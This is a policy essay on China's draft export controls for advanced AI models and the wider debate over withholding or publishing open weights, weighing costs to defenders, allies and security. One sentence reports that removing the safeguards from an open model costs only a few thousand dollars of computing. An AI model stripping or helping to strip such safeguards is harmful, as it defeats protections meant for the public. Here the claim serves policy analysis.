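China's government can now restrict the release of the strongest open weights, as advocates of restriction once wanted Washington to do, because it has authority over the companies that publish them. So far it has mostly encouraged open release. On 17 July 2026 President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries should "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing".

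In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) warns against reading too much into that line. Xi's next point was about risk and control, and the phrase about open source goes back to a 2017 plan that predates modern language models. Webster reasons that Beijing could have stopped the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, so officials must have found the risk acceptable. He doubts that fear of dissidents will change their minds, because the best models need expensive hardware and the state watches the Chinese internet closely, but he thinks a cyber threat to Chinese interests could well change them.

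Two months after Webster wrote this, China's commerce ministry proposed its first export controls on advanced AI models. The draft of 16 October would require a licence to export the core technology of a large model, including its weights, if the model meets any one of three conditions. ChinaTalk lists them:

- Its training took at least 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in the American rule.
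- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks among the world's top ten on some measure, such as performance, safety or use.

No released Chinese model was known to have crossed the first threshold, but four, including Kimi K3, had crossed the second. The top-ten condition is loose enough that it could cover almost any leading Chinese model.

The draft is milder than this suggests. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that technology already in the public domain would be exempt, exports involving open-source AI could get automatic licences, and foreigners could still use Chinese models online. One part, a requirement to register exports of the listed technologies in advance, took effect immediately. The registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which may refer to open releases, according to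 ChinaTalk.

Most commentators see the draft as preparation rather than a ban. The Indian Express' *China's AI export order is a switch, not a wall* argues that almost nothing changes for exporters today, but that Beijing can now monitor, slow or stop AI exports when it chooses. Thorbecke's *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* agrees. *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, an October paper from the Washington research group CNAS, sees signs that China may be moving away from its long-standing openness and asks what that would mean for countries that want their own AI.

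The public could comment until 15 November, and the final rules may differ. Companies had a reason to hurry because anything they published first would be exempt. That same month, Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is above the 2-trillion threshold. It may have been rushing to beat the rule or may have expected an automatic licence.

If Beijing stopped open releases, Russia and the American companies that now build on Qwen and Kimi would suffer more than the PLA, which could still get models directly from the developers. Because anyone can download a public release, Beijing could favour Russia over the United States only by stopping public releases and sharing the weights privately.

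### What withholding costs

Defenders of openness say that restriction would take useful tools from people who protect computer systems. They most often cite the July break-in at Hugging Face, whose chief executive, Clément Delangue, said that his staff could not have dealt with it using a closed service. Advocates of restriction can answer that closed developers could give trusted defenders a less restricted version. On 26 June, for example, the government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to selected American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. But this helps only the selected organisations, and attackers may well target others.

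Withholding weights would also hurt allies. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* describes an index of government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China. Of the 40 language-model projects that disclose how they work, 19 build on an open-weight base, 17 start from scratch and 4 do both, so more than half depend at least partly on somebody else's weights. If American developers offered none, many of these governments would choose a Chinese base, as Singapore's program already has, instead of paying for their own pretraining.

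The June shutdown, which left Fable unavailable to most of the world for almost three weeks, made closed American models look less dependable too. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that President Emmanuel Macron of France warned at the G7 summit that American AI companies and their customers would both suffer if Washington could "turn off the switch" overnight. CFG, a European research group, argues that adopting Chinese open models uncritically only replaces one dependence with another. However, nobody can switch off a copy that a government already runs on its own servers.

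Restriction advocates answer that all these costs come from a period when open models were fairly weak, and that the past is a poor guide to more capable releases. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* makes the general point that openness raises the stakes as models improve. A few months' head start is worth little to an army if the model is a chatbot that summarises reports, but could be worth a great deal if the model can break into well-defended networks. The House chairmen write that removing the safeguards from GLM-5.3 takes only a few thousand dollars of computing. Withholding Llama would have achieved little in 2023, but that doesn't settle what a developer should do with a much stronger model in 2027.

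This is a good argument against a permanent rule that everything may be published. It doesn't show that American restraint would work, because a more dangerous model can have a close substitute too. Whether restraint would work depends on how far the new model is ahead of the best one already available to download. Özcan and colleagues propose deciding each release by a risk assessment, with several levels of access between fully closed and fully open. Such an assessment could include how long a substitute would likely take to appear.

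The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes a similar bargain. American labs want an antitrust exemption so that they can cooperate against theft and distillation. In return, they would publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, each after an independent risk evaluation. The institute admits that the range of suitable models is narrow, because they have to be good enough to beat the Chinese ones and still safe enough to publish. That narrow range also limits what a rival could gain. If an American release were two months ahead of the best Chinese open model, a PLA contractor would save about two months by using it. If it had no lead, the contractor would gain almost nothing, but developers elsewhere would have less reason to give up Qwen.
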